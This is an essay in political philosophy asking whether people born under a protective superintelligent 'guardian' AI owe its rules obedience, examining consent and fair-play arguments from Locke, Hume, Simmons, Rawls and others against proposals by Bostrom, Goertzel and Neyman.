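# Do heirs owe compliance to a protective order they never chose? Fair play, benefit and consent

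## What is an inherited protective order, and what would it mean to owe it compliance?

A protective order is a standing arrangement of rules and enforcement whose main purpose is to keep people safe from grave dangers. Its closest familiar counterpart is a state's army, police and criminal law. Most people who live under such an order were born into it and are safer because of it, but they had no hand in making it and were never asked for their consent. The problem of political obligation is whether they have a moral duty to obey its rules because they are its rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), the phrase seems to be no older than T. H. Green's Oxford lectures of 1879–80, but the problem goes back at least to Sophocles' *Antigone*, from around 440 BCE.

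Suppose that one generation, the founders, builds an artificial intelligence with the power and the task of protecting humanity from catastrophes such as engineered plagues or a war that nobody would survive. Call such a system a guardian. The founders eventually die. Their descendants, the heirs, grow up under the guardian's protection, and some of them are alive only because of it. Eventually an heir dislikes one of its rules and wonders why she should obey it. She never voted for the guardian or signed an agreement to obey it. No such guardian exists, and almost nobody has written about her case directly. The relevant arguments are about states, and the philosophers who made them did not apply them to machines.

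### Who has proposed a guardian

The idea of a guardian is at least about two decades old. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used "singleton" to mean a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) would all qualify. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and noted that it might then last for ever. When an ordinary state goes wrong, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, and some of its people may leave. He saw that people under a bad singleton would lose these remedies, because it would have no neighbours and they would have nowhere to go.

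In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a more temporary order, run by a mildly superhuman system with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a very large force of robots. It would hold off dangerous technologies while people worked out how to build something better, and would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he admitted was somewhat arbitrary. It would also have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand, which gives the living some control over it. Still, 200 years is seven or eight generations, so most of the people who lived under the system would be heirs. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also allowed for a permanent version. His more recent *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe,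 Part 1* argues for a decentralised network under collective governance, and against putting a single sovereign in charge.

Among later proposals, which go by names such as "guardian AI", the most useful here is a modest one from Neyman (2025), *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. Its model is the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. Neyman's artificial superintelligence (ASI) would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival systems that might overpower it, and would leave ordinary crime to ordinary governments. Neyman recognises the danger of binding people not yet born, and imagines a treaty of 1700 in which England gave the other great powers its parts of Canada in return for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Nobody today should honour that treaty, in part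 because the powers of 1700 could not speak for people now living. But one can surely raise the same objection to the night watchman, whose duties a few major powers would write and only a consensus of major powers could amend or retire. Neyman would presumably reply that the role is narrow and settles very little, but the heirs would still have no say in what it does settle.

In November 2026, people argued publicly over whether to hand such powers to a machine at all. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping people in charge. Anthropic replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human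 control and that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will; Axios stood by its story. Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. The people in this dispute are would-be founders, who can still argue over whether to create such an order, whereas heirs are born after others have decided.

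### Guardians A, B and C

What an heir could owe depends a good deal on what the guardian needs from her, and the proposals differ on this.

Guardian A finds the plague and neutralises it without needing anything from the heirs, and most people never hear of it. Bostrom imagined a machine much like this, hardly detectable in daily life, which would act only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions". The heirs would have very little to comply with, apart from leaving the guardian alone.

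Guardian B works only if nearly everyone refrains from certain dangerous technologies and accepts inspection. Neyman's night watchman comes close to this, since it would block or audit any attempt to train a rival system and would watch for people preparing biological weapons. Under guardian B, the heirs share the burden of protection, because some give up research they would have liked to do and all put up with inspectors.

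Guardian C needs everything guardian B needs, plus labour or taxes. Bostrom lists taxation among the powers of a singleton. But a guardian need not be expensive for the heirs. Neyman suggests letting the night watchman earn its own resources by trading in the world economy.

Guardians A and B differ in strength. In one of Neyman's examples, the night watchman sees a country preparing an invasion, tells it that the invasion will fail, and if necessary destroys its weapons without hurting anyone. A machine that could do the same to every hidden laboratory on Earth would not depend on anybody's restraint, so it would be guardian A even if it issued rules. Guardian B must be weaker, a machine that can catch a few breaches but would fail if there were thousands. Only then does the heirs' compliance help protect anyone, and several of the arguments for a duty to comply assume that it does.

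### Doing good, using force, ruling and being obeyed

Suppose an heir under guardian B runs a small biology laboratory. The rules forbid her to keep a certain machine for making DNA unless she registers it and allows inspections. She knows her work is harmless, and nobody would copy her if she kept the machine secretly. Her situation raises four questions that are easy to confuse.

One question is whether the order does good, that is, whether people are safer under it and at what sacrifice. Even if it clearly does good, it is a separate question whether the guardian may use force against an heir. Someone can be justified in using force without having any authority. A passer-by may knock a knife out of an attacker's hand, but doesn't acquire a right to give the attacker orders the following week. Similarly, a guardian might be justified in stopping someone from releasing a virus but have no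 standing to direct anybody's life.

Philosophers usually call that standing, a right to make and enforce rules, legitimacy. Doing good does not seem to be enough to establish it. David Estlund argues that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to govern, and Rost (2026) applies this point to superintelligent rulers in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. The last question is whether the heir has a duty to obey.

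On the traditional view, a government's right to rule is simply a right to be obeyed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes some attempts to separate the right to rule from the duty to obey. Kent Greenawalt held that people owe a legitimate government only non-interference, which is less than obedience. Thomas Christiano objected that disobedience is interference. A batter who lets the umpire watch every pitch and make every call, but refuses to leave the batter's box when he is out, has still interfered with the umpire. Patrick Durning and others therefore narrowed the duty further, so that people must only avoid obstructing the government as it issues and enforces commands. The encyclopedia notes the odd result that a citizen with no duty to pay taxes may still have a duty not to stop the collector from taking the money.

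The result looks less odd for a guardian. A guardian can do much of its work without help, and sabotaging it could kill everyone. It makes sense that our biologist could have a strong duty not to disable the inspection system but no duty to fill in its forms. We need an argument to show that she also has a duty to fill them in.

### What a duty to obey would add

She has other reasons to comply. One is prudence, since the guardian may catch her. Green set prudence aside because he wanted to know what makes obedience right, and the risk of disobeying doesn't make it right. She also has ordinary moral duties, such as not releasing a pathogen, which would bind her even if there were no guardian and no rules. Where a rule only forbids what is wrong anyway, political obligation gives her one more reason to do what she already had to do.

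Rules usually cover more than that. To work for a whole population, a rule has to forbid possession as well as misuse, set a threshold somewhere, and apply to careful people as well as careless ones. Our biologist's unregistered machine endangers nobody, so if she has a moral reason to register it, it can only be that the rule requires her to. A theory of political obligation has to supply that reason.

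*The Duty to Obey the Law* (Edmundson, 2004) quotes Matthew Kramer's summary of the conditions philosophers set for such a duty, which must be prima facie, comprehensively applicable, universally borne and content-independent. A prima facie duty can be defeated by stronger moral reasons, so nobody in this debate is defending blind obedience. "Comprehensively applicable" means that the duty covers the whole body of rules, and "universally borne" means that it falls on everyone who lives under them. Together these two conditions are usually called generality. Generality is demanding, and in the case of guardian B it is also a practical requirement, because the system works only if nearly everyone holds back. An argument that bound only the heirs who had volunteered would therefore be of little use.

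Content-independence means that the rule gives her a reason to act whatever the merits of the act it requires. Suppose the guardian bans the unlicensed making of DNA strands above a certain length, and the biologist thinks the limit is too low. If she has a political obligation, it still binds her even if she is right, although she remains free to call the limit foolish and press for a change. Joseph Raz holds that the rule excludes some of the considerations she could otherwise have acted on, while his critics hold that it is just one more reason to weigh against the others.

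Laura Valentini, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, thinks that consent can produce a content-independent duty and that fair play cannot. George Klosko, the leading defender of fair play, would give up the requirement of content-independence. Without it, an argument might bind the heirs only to the rules that actually protect people.

Even if the duty exists, it might carry almost no weight. In 1973, M. B. E. Smith gave the example of a driver who runs a stop sign when the road is clear and nobody is watching. This breaks the law, but it hardly seems a wrong worth mentioning. Nor does murder seem any worse for being illegal. Smith concluded that any duty to obey the law is "at most of trifling weight". The secret DNA machine seems much like the stop sign case, at least if the biologist is as careful as she thinks.

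### Four grounds, and the philosophers who reject them all

Such a duty could come from consent, if people agreed to obey, in words or by their conduct. It could come from fair play, if those who benefit from other people's restraint in following rules owe them similar restraint. It could come from gratitude, if people owe a return to whoever has done them good and obedience is the fitting return. Or it could come from a natural duty, which everyone has regardless of agreement or benefit, such as a duty to support just institutions or to help protect other people's rights.

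Several of these arguments already appear in Plato's *Crito*. An Athenian jury condemned Socrates to death in 399 BCE, and his friends arranged an escape, but he refused to go. He argued that by living so long in Athens he had made an agreement with its laws, and that running away would mistreat the people he least ought to mistreat. The Stanford entry reads the second argument as an early form of the argument from fair play. Socrates also appealed to his upbringing under the laws, and asked how a city could survive if private persons set aside the verdicts of its courts. The arguments are sketchy, and Crito hardly resists them.

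Some philosophers also base the duty to comply on membership, arguing that citizens have duties to their political community as sons and daughters have duties to a family they did not choose. But protection by the same machine is probably not enough to make people the kind of community that creates such duties.

None of these theories is generally accepted, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a growing consensus that none of them succeeds. Their failure would not prove that there is no duty to obey. Theories of morality in general are no better established, and few people infer that nothing is right or wrong. Philosophical anarchists, however, do conclude that there is no general duty to obey even a just state, though most of them do not think that anyone must therefore abolish the state.

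Robert Paul Wolff argued that there could not be such a duty. He held that each person's primary obligation is to be autonomous, which he defined as "the refusal to be ruled", and that obeying a command because it is a command violates this obligation. He allowed one exception, a direct democracy in which every citizen approves every law. A guardian that all the founders had voted for would not meet this condition a generation later, because the heirs had no vote. However, Wolff's argument seems too broad, because it would also rule out promises and contracts. A. John Simmons, himself a philosophical anarchist, called it a failed attempt.

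Simmons, Raz and Smith allow that a duty to obey is possible, but they hold that each argument for it fails given how people actually live. On their view, the only people with anything like a general duty are the few who have expressly accepted it, for example by swearing an oath of citizenship. This anarchism is milder in practice than its name suggests. An heir who accepts it still may not endanger anyone, which is reason enough to comply where guardian B forbids only what is dangerous. She disagrees with the guardian about the harmless machine in the back room. John Horton has replied, about states, that political life could not go on much as before if people gave up the idea of obligation. The worry is more serious for guardian B than for most states, because its protection would fail if enough heirs each decided that their own breach was harmless and some of them were wrong.

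## Do people consent to an order by living under it?

Our biologist's case would be easy to settle if she had freely promised to register her machines, because she would then have a reason to register the harmless one too. But she has promised nothing, and neither have most citizens of most states. Philosophers who base political obligation on consent have therefore had to rely on tacit consent, which people give by conduct or silence instead of words. John Locke gave the classic account of it in two chapters of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), *Of Paternal Power* and *Of the Beginning of Political Societies*. He was arguing against writers who held that people are born subjects, so he wrote a good deal about people in the heirs' position.

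### Locke on fathers, land and highways

Locke begins by denying that founders can consent for their heirs. A man must keep his own promises, but he "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity". A grown son is as free as his father, and the father can no more give away his son's liberty than a stranger's.

Locke argues that being born somewhere does not make anyone a subject either. A child born in France to English parents is not a subject of the king of England, he says, because the child needs permission to enjoy an English subject's privileges. Nor is the child a subject of the king of France, because his father may take him away and bring him up as he pleases. Locke concludes that a child is born "a subject of no country or government". The child stays under his parents' authority until he can reason for himself, and may then choose which political society to join.

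Yet nearly everybody ends up under the same government as his parents. Locke attributes this to property. When a landowner joined a commonwealth, he put his land under its laws along with himself, and whoever later inherits or buys the land takes it on that condition. This gives a father no special power over his son, since a Frenchman could impose the same condition on an Englishman by leaving him an estate in France. Because the son may refuse the estate, Locke calls taking it "a voluntary submission". Sons submit one at a time as they come of age, so people overlook their consent and conclude that they were subjects by nature.

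Many people inherit no land, so Locke also counts mere presence in a government's territory as tacit consent. He holds that anyone who possesses or enjoys any part of that territory tacitly consents to obey the government's laws, whether he owns an estate, takes a lodging for a week or is "barely travelling freely on the highway".

He then limits what this consent can do. The obligation begins and ends with the enjoyment. A landowner who has consented only tacitly may give up his land and leave, and may either join another commonwealth or found a new one *in vacuis locis*, in empty places. Someone who has consented expressly may not. He remains a subject for life, unless the government dissolves or casts him out. Tacit consent also does not make anyone a member of the society. Foreigners who spend their lives under a government's protection must obey its laws, but they are like a guest in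 another family's house, who follows the rules as long as he stays. (Locke had earlier written as if taking over the family land did make the son a member, and it is not obvious how the two passages fit together.)

### When there are no empty places

An heir under a worldwide guardian has consented by Locke's test, because she lives on Earth and the guardian's rules cover all of it. But Locke's limits on tacit consent assume that she could leave the territory and go on living.

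The freedom to leave is the condition that plainly fails, because there is no other order for her to join and no unclaimed land on which to start one. Her obligation still begins and ends with her enjoyment of the order, but that enjoyment now lasts until she dies. So by walking down a road she takes on the lifelong subjection that Locke reserved for people who had expressly promised it.

The argument from inheritance is also weaker when an order covers the whole Earth. According to Locke, a condition on land binds only those who are willing to take the land on that condition. A son can avoid the condition by turning down the farm, but people born under a planetary order have no such choice. If founders could attach conditions to the whole Earth, they could bind their descendants as firmly as a contract would, and Locke's rule that fathers cannot bind their sons would protect nobody.

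Locke came close to considering this case. His opponents argued that, since everyone is born under some government, nobody is free to begin a new one. He replied mockingly that there could then be only "one lawful government in the world", and that they had only to show which it was. He also pointed to the many small commonwealths founded by people who had left their birthplaces, which he said multiplied "as long as there was room enough".

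A defender of Locke might say that a guardian is not a commonwealth, and that under Neyman's night watchman ordinary states survive, so an heir who dislikes one can still move to another. Her freedom to move may well preserve her tacit consent to the laws of Portugal, but not to the guardian's rules, which would be the same in Portugal and Japan. Founders could let people leave the guardian's reach by settling on other planets. But the settlers could then build the weapons the guardian exists to prevent, so cautious founders seem unlikely to allow it.

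### Hume's objections

David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that consent has almost nothing to do with the governments we actually have. He accepted that consent can justify a government, and called it "surely the best and most sacred" foundation where it exists. He also allowed that the earliest governments must have rested on consent of a kind, because no single person is strong enough to subdue a multitude.

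Hume argued that nearly all governments began in conquest or usurpation. The English were proud of their Revolution of 1688, but a majority of seven hundred people had decided it for nearly ten million. In Athens, less than a tenth of those who had to obey the laws ever voted on them, counting women, slaves and foreigners. The founders of a guardian might do better, perhaps by holding a worldwide referendum, but that would not show that their heirs had consented. Hume points out that an original contract could bind later generations only if fathers could bind their children, which Locke's own side denies.

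Hume's argument against tacit consent rests on what people believe. Staying can express a choice only if the person who stays thinks they have one. Most people suppose that they were born owing allegiance, and they ask about its origin no more than about the cause of gravity. Hume imagines a usurper who holds a country for ten or twelve years with troops so well disciplined that nobody murmurs. The people are overjoyed when their native prince returns, yet they live under him just as they lived under the usurper. If living there amounts to consent, they consented to both. Hume's point about belief seems to rule out tacit consent to guardian A, since people cannot agree to something they have never heard of. Under guardian B the heirs would know about the inspectors, but those who had grown up with them might not see them as a matter of choice.

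Even if people realise they might leave, Hume asks whether a poor peasant is free to go when he knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. He compares this to saying that a man accepts a captain's rule by staying on a ship, "though he was carried on board while asleep" and would drown if he left. A generous state could help the peasant by paying his fare and teaching him a language, but no such help would free the man on the ship. An heir under a worldwide guardian is in the same position as that man, with nowhere else to go. Hume thought the truest tacit consent was that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws, but nobody could come to a worldwide order from outside.

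Hume argues that generations cannot each choose their own government because human generations overlap, unlike those of silkworms and butterflies. If one generation left all at once and another replaced it, the newcomers might choose a government without regard to their ancestors. But people die and are born every hour, so the young must conform to the government they find for the sake of stability. The terms "founders" and "heirs" tend to hide the same overlap under a protective order. There would be no day when the founders had all gone and the heirs could meet to decide. A guardian could hold a vote every twenty years, which would surely be better than none, but a girl who turned eighteen the week after a vote would live under other people's decision until she was nearly forty.

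Hume's last argument would apply even if everybody had consented. He says that some moral duties, such as love of children and pity for the unfortunate, have an instinct behind them. Others, among them keeping promises and obeying magistrates, go against our inclinations, and we accept them only because we see that society needs them. If people must obey because they promised to, we still have to explain why they must keep promises. Hume's explanation is that people could not safely deal with one another otherwise. But a similar explanation already accounts for obedience, since society could not survive without magistrates. He concludes that we "gain nothing by resolving" the duty to obey into the duty to keep promises.

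This is probably the weakest of his objections. Even if promising exists because it is useful, a promise still specifies who owes what to whom, and the needs of society may not do this by themselves. Society can survive our biologist's secret machine, so the general need for order does not obviously give her a reason to register it, but a promise to register it would. Hume shows at most that consent would be unnecessary if the general need were enough to bind each person directly, and much of the philosophical dispute is about whether it is enough.

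### When silence counts as agreement

Hume's examples leave room for a defender to say that some silence really is consent. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, agrees, and gives an ordinary case. At the end of a board meeting the chairman announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and that everyone must attend. He asks for objections, and nobody speaks. The members have now agreed to come on Tuesday. Simmons thinks that silence has this effect only under five conditions:

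1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person is aware of this.
2. There is a reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting are reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for the person who objects.

If the chairman required objectors to turn a perfect back handspring, they might stay silent only because they couldn't do one. Their silence would be even weaker evidence of consent if he required them to cut off an arm at the elbow.

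No state that Simmons knows of gives its citizens such a choice, but a guardian could partly provide one. Suppose every heir receives the rules in plain language on her eighteenth birthday, with a year to consider them and a form to return if she objects. This takes care of awareness and timing, but the consequences of objecting are still a problem. If the guardian expels her, she has nowhere to go, and if it punishes her, fear explains why the others kept quiet.

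Suppose instead that the guardian files the objector's form and goes on inspecting her laboratory as before. Objecting is now easy and safe, and all five conditions seem to hold. But her objection has not released her from anything, so it is hard to see how her neighbour's silence could have created a duty. At the board meeting, by contrast, an objection could have changed what the members owed. The heirs' silence can create a duty only if an objection could have prevented it.

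Simmons thinks Locke mistook other things for consent. People who use a highway are not telling anyone that they agree to obey. At most, fairness or gratitude might oblige them to obey in return for the benefit, as if they had agreed to. Approval is not consent either. An heir may admire the guardian all her life without ever agreeing to obey it.

Hanna Pitkin also objected that if everyone inside the territory consents, people consent to even the worst tyranny. Simmons answers on Locke's behalf that consent may be necessary for obligation without being sufficient. A promise to help a friend commit murder is a real promise, but it creates no obligation. Locke held that nobody can put himself under another's "absolute, arbitrary power" by agreeing to it. On his view, even an heir who had signed her name would owe nothing to a guardian that could do whatever it liked with her.

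### Being glad to stay

*Consent by Residence* (Puryear 2019) is the fullest recent defence of the Lockean view. Puryear argues that a person can consent without intending to. At a port terminal in Barbados, he read a sign stating that anyone who entered would count as consenting to a search. He walked in to see the town, but he still consented to the search. He also argues that people can consent without knowing it, provided they should have known. Most educated adults understand that they submit to another country's laws by entering it, and Puryear thinks it is a small step to see that they do the same by staying in their own.

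Puryear replies to Hume's point about the ship with an example from Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. A man wakes in a locked room with someone he has been longing to talk to. He cannot leave, but he is glad to be there, so he stays willingly. Puryear contrasts him with Michael Otsuka's example of a person who climbs a tree to escape a flood and chooses the tree only because the water is worse. He estimates that most residents of a liberal democracy are like the man in the room, and that probably fewer than one in ten Americans would rather live elsewhere. He grants that people who want to leave and cannot have not consented by staying, and that desires produced by brainwashing don't count.

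Of all the defences, this one suits a worldwide guardian best, because it doesn't require that people be able to leave. Most heirs would be glad to be on Earth, but that has very little to do with the guardian. Puryear himself claims only that people willingly remain, not that they willingly accept the state's authority. Staying in a country at least expresses a preference for that country over others, but staying on Earth expresses a preference for being alive, which heirs would have under a good guardian, a bad one or none. In Barbados, the sign could make Puryear's walking into the terminal count as consent because he could have refused by staying out, which an heir cannot do.

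### The surgeon and the ship's captain

Still, an agreement can bind someone who had no decent alternative. In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume gave the example of a dangerously wounded man who promises a surgeon a fair sum to cure him. The man must pay, although the alternative was death, whereas someone who promises money to a robber need not. Hume thought that the motives in the two cases were much the same, and that we treat them differently because it is useful to do so. Lecture notes from Pomona College compare this passage with the one about the ship to consider whether a state is more like the surgeon or the captain.

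The political philosopher Harry Beran used a similar case to defend consent. A man with a fatal illness dislikes hospitals and had no say in their rules, but if he promises to follow the rules in order to be admitted, he must follow them. Klosko (1991), in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, accepts this and asks how the case differs from robbery. He proposes a condition he calls independence, which requires that whoever receives the promise did not create the danger in order to extract it. If an agent of the hospital had infected the man with a virus that only that hospital could cure, and the hospital demanded half his income for life, his promise would not bind him. Klosko thinks that a state which tells its residents to consent or leave fails this test, because they were living there undisturbed until the state threatened them with exile.

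At first, a guardian seems to be in the same position as the hospital, because it did not create plagues and the heirs would face them even if the guardian did not exist. Suppose it told our biologist, "Accept the rules, or take your chances with the plague." If she accepted, her promise would seem to bind her just as the patient's does.

But guardian B could hardly make her that offer. It cannot safely protect her neighbours from an engineered plague while leaving her exposed, since she might infect them. Nor can it let her opt out of inspection. If she refuses, she faces the guardian's own enforcement, and a promise made to avoid that is closer to the promise made to the robber. The danger might also be less independent than it looks. If the founders had helped to start a race to build superintelligent systems, they would share responsibility for the danger their machine now protects against.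 Or the heirs might have let their own defences decay because they had a guardian, so that its withdrawal would leave them worse off than if nobody had built it. Klosko says that we should read the condition broadly, so these cases would at least put the promise in doubt.

Another, simpler difference is that the wounded man spoke to the surgeon. A surgeon may be right to operate on an unconscious patient, but the patient has not promised anything by lying there, and neither has the man asleep on the ship. The comparison with surgery therefore helps a guardian only if it asks the heirs for their agreement instead of assuming it.

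### Asking the heirs, and letting them refuse

In 1987, Beran proposed that states formally invite their members to accept an obligation to obey, and that those who refused be allowed to emigrate, secede with like-minded others, or move to a territory the state set aside for dissenters. Klosko objects that secession helps only people who live among others who want the same thing, and that life in a dissenters' territory has all the disadvantages of exile plus a stigma. Simmons argues more generally that people who leave cannot take with them the things they value most, such as home, family and friends.

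The proposal has another problem under a guardian. People could not emigrate, and a seceding country or a dissenters' territory would offer a way out only if it were free of the guardian's rules. An engineered virus made there without inspection might escape and kill people on the other side of the world, but if the guardian kept inspecting, the people there would still be under its rules. Guardian A, which needs nothing from anybody, could let people refuse without much risk, while Guardian B could not. The heirs could therefore most easily have a real choice under the guardian that least needs their consent.

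Perhaps refusal could have milder consequences. Michael Walzer suggested that young people might choose to become "resident aliens at home", permanently giving up their political rights and avoiding conscription except in an emergency. An heir who refused might likewise lose her vote on changes to the guardian's rules. But Walzer's resident aliens must still obey the law and help to defend the society if it faces destruction, and heirs who refused would still have to admit the inspectors. As Klosko says of Walzer, if people have these duties even after explicitly refusing to consent, the duties must come from something other than consent. David Estlund would say that a refusal is void if it was wrong to refuse, but the resulting duty does not depend on what the heir has actually agreed to.

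Klosko thinks the most promising scheme is what he calls "Hobbes's choice", in which the state withdraws its protection from anyone who refuses. The police ignore the refuser's calls, and perhaps she wears special clothing so they can identify her. Criminals would soon learn to recognise the clothing, and nearly everyone would consent. The scheme might even satisfy the independence condition, since the state only returns her to the dangers she would face without it. However, the state would also have to stop refusers from forming armed bands to protect themselves, which would leave them worse off than they would be without the state. A guardian would have this problem in an extreme form. The obvious way for refusers to protect themselves would be to build their own guardian, which is one of the things Neyman's night watchman exists to prevent.

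### Voting, and calling for help

Other philosophers look for consent in what people do after growing up under a government. John Plamenatz held that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Steinberger adds everyday acts such as calling the police or the fire department, sending children to a public school and using a public library, which he regards as active participation in state institutions.

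Simmons replies that the average voter does not intend to consent to anything. Voting may show that she approves of a candidate, but approval is not a promise to obey. The libertarian writer Aaron Ross Powell adds that someone may vote only to get the least bad result, much as he might hand his wallet to a mugger. Powell also asks what would count as refusing consent if not voting counts as giving it.

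Plamenatz's argument applies only if the heirs have something to vote on. Neyman's arrangement gives the major powers a say but not an ordinary heir, though she may help elect one of their governments. Goertzel's AI Nanny would avoid what a large majority opposed, but it would predict people's objections rather than hold a vote. To obtain this kind of consent, a guardian would have to let the heirs choose its overseers or amend its rules, and abide by the result. Even then, the biologist could withhold consent by not voting.

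Steinberger's argument requires services that people can ask for and can do without. Guardian A offers none, because it protects everybody whether they ask or not. Guardian B might run an emergency line for laboratory accidents. If our biologist called it after a spill, she would plausibly be agreeing to do what the emergency team told her, and perhaps to let them search the building. But it seems implausible that she would also be agreeing to register every machine she bought for the rest of her life.

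Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent rather than as residence. This may be a better test of whether a government is legitimate, and it gives the heirs a way to refuse. But Hume's usurper faced no open dissent for ten years because his soldiers prevented it. A guardian would have to leave its opponents free to organise against it before their silence could count as consent, and the heirs who did organise would not have consented.

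## What does the principle of fair play require?

Consent theorists look for something the heir has done that could bind her to obey, whereas the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart looked at what other people have done. In his 1955 article *Are There Any Natural Rights?*, he traced political obligation to "mutuality of restrictions". When people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict their liberty, Hart held, those who have submitted to the rules when required have "a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited". This is the principle of fair play, or fairness. In *The Principle of Fair Play*, Simmons (1979) calls Hart's version the first concise one, although the philosopher C. D. Broad had alluded to the idea in 1916.

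### Owing it to the other passengers

Suppose a town's trains have no barriers, but passengers must buy a ticket before they board. Tosi (2018), in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, asks what is wrong with travelling without one. The other passengers have followed the rule, and the fare-dodger enjoys what their payments provide while refusing to pay himself. According to the principle of fair play, he owes it to them to buy a ticket, even though he promised nothing and the train would have run without his money.

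Hart thought the same about law. Officials may have the authority to enforce the rules, but members owe obedience to the other members who cooperate, and those members have the right to demand it. So if our biologist has such a duty under guardian B, she owes it to the people who have registered their own machines and let the inspectors in. Under guardian A nobody gives anything up, so there is no restraint for her to match. Tosi argues more generally that when taking part requires no sacrifice, someone who gives nothing back may be ungrateful but is not unfair.

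Hart's explanation of why other people's restraint can bind someone is part of a larger argument, which Pomona College's *Hart on Natural Rights Notes for March 22* outline. He held that to have a right is to have a justification for controlling someone else's freedom, and that nobody would need such a justification unless people had an equal right to be free. Someone who benefits from others following the rules but ignores them himself has more freedom than they do. Requiring him to follow the rules too makes their freedom equal again. Hart accepted that other moral reasons can outweigh this duty.

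### Rawls's five conditions

The American philosopher John Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, took the idea from Hart and called it the duty of fair play. His examples include a tax-dodger who accepts the benefits of government but will not help pay for them, and a worker who enjoys the higher wages and shorter hours a union has won but refuses to join and pay dues. Union members call such workers free riders. Rawls admitted that he was stretching the word "unfair", which people more often apply to exploiting a loophole than to breaking a rule. He added that nobody can escape the duty by denouncing the practice only when her own turn comes to obey. If she rejects it, she should say so in advance, as an heir certainly could, and avoid its benefits as far as possible.

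In 1964 Rawls went further and argued that the moral obligation to obey the law is a special case of this duty. He dismissed rather quickly the possibility that it might rest on a principle of its own, as the blog post *Rawls, Fair Play and Legal Obligation* (2011) points out. His statement of the principle, which Simmons quotes in full, comes to five conditions:

1. The scheme is just, and it benefits everyone who takes part.
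2. It yields its benefits only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates.
3. Cooperating requires some sacrifice, or at least some loss of liberty.
4. Someone who does not cooperate can still share in the benefits, as long as nearly all the others do their part.
5. The person has accepted the benefits.

When all five conditions hold, she has a duty to do her part. Hart had required only that she benefit, not that she accept the benefit, and this difference became central once Robert Nozick attacked the principle.

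### A hundred households and a dyke

The fourth condition describes a familiar problem, illustrated here by a hundred households living behind a dyke that needs constant repair. Each household's contribution costs it 10 and makes every household, itself included, better off by 0.3. One household's position is as follows.

| | It contributes | It shirks |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 others contribute | 20 | 29.7 |
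| None of the others contributes | −9.7 | 0 |

If every household contributes 10, each gets 30 and nets 20. A lone shirker contributes nothing and gets 29.7. Whatever the others do, a household is 9.7 better off if it shirks, because contributing 10 brings it only 0.3 in return. But if all hundred households shirk for this reason, each ends up with 0 instead of 20. Rawls (1999) makes the same observation about taxes in *A Theory of Justice*. A dollar of tax may do far more good than a dollar the taxpayer spends on himself, yet very little of that good returns to him.

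Rawls describes a second difficulty, which affects people who are willing to do their share. If only thirty-three households contribute, each puts in 10, gets back 9.9, and would have done better not to contribute. So a fair-minded household may hold back simply because it suspects that others will. Rawls thought this fear plagues disarmament agreements, and it would presumably trouble laboratories asked to give up dangerous research that their rivals might continue in secret.

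If one household shirks, each of its neighbours nets 19.7 instead of 20, a loss they would hardly notice. They would lose the same 0.3 if a household were too ill to contribute, and they would not resent it. They resent the shirker because he benefits from their work while leaving it to them.

Still, the ninety-nine losses of 0.3 add up to 29.7, nearly three times what the shirker saved, so someone who cared only about total harm could also object to him. To separate that complaint from one of unfairness, suppose instead that the dyke gives every household 30 as long as at least ninety contribute, and that further contributions add nothing. A lone shirker now nets 30, while his neighbours net 20, the same as if he had contributed. He has made nobody worse off, and the village's total gain has risen from 2,000 to 2,010. If his neighbours still have a complaint, as it seems they do, it can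 only be one of fairness.

### Why it looked better than consent

The second version of the dyke shows how fair play differs from usefulness. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total good they produce, would apparently have to approve of the shirker if nobody found out and copied him. Utilitarians have this trouble with obligations generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a debtor who could do more good by giving his money to charity than by repaying his creditors. Hart objected that utilitarians leave out whom the duty is owed to. Even if they count the bad example that disobedience sets, they explain only why disobedience does damage, not why those who have cooperated have a special claim.

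Fair play therefore gives our biologist a reason to register her machine, even though it is harmless. Other careful people have registered equally harmless machines, and the system that protects her depends on those registrations.

Under fair play, unlike consent, an heir's duty doesn't come from any undertaking of her own. Hart thought that the social contract theorists were right to look for political obligation in the relations between members of a particular society, but wrong to treat those relations as a promise. Simmons points out that people can accept a benefit without realising that it commits them to anything, but they cannot consent without realising what consent involves. Tosi brings the two principles closer together by comparing the rules of a scheme to the terms of a contract, and accepting the benefits to signing it. But he treats acceptance as a state of mind that needs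 no outward sign, so the defender of fair play does not have to interpret anybody's silence.

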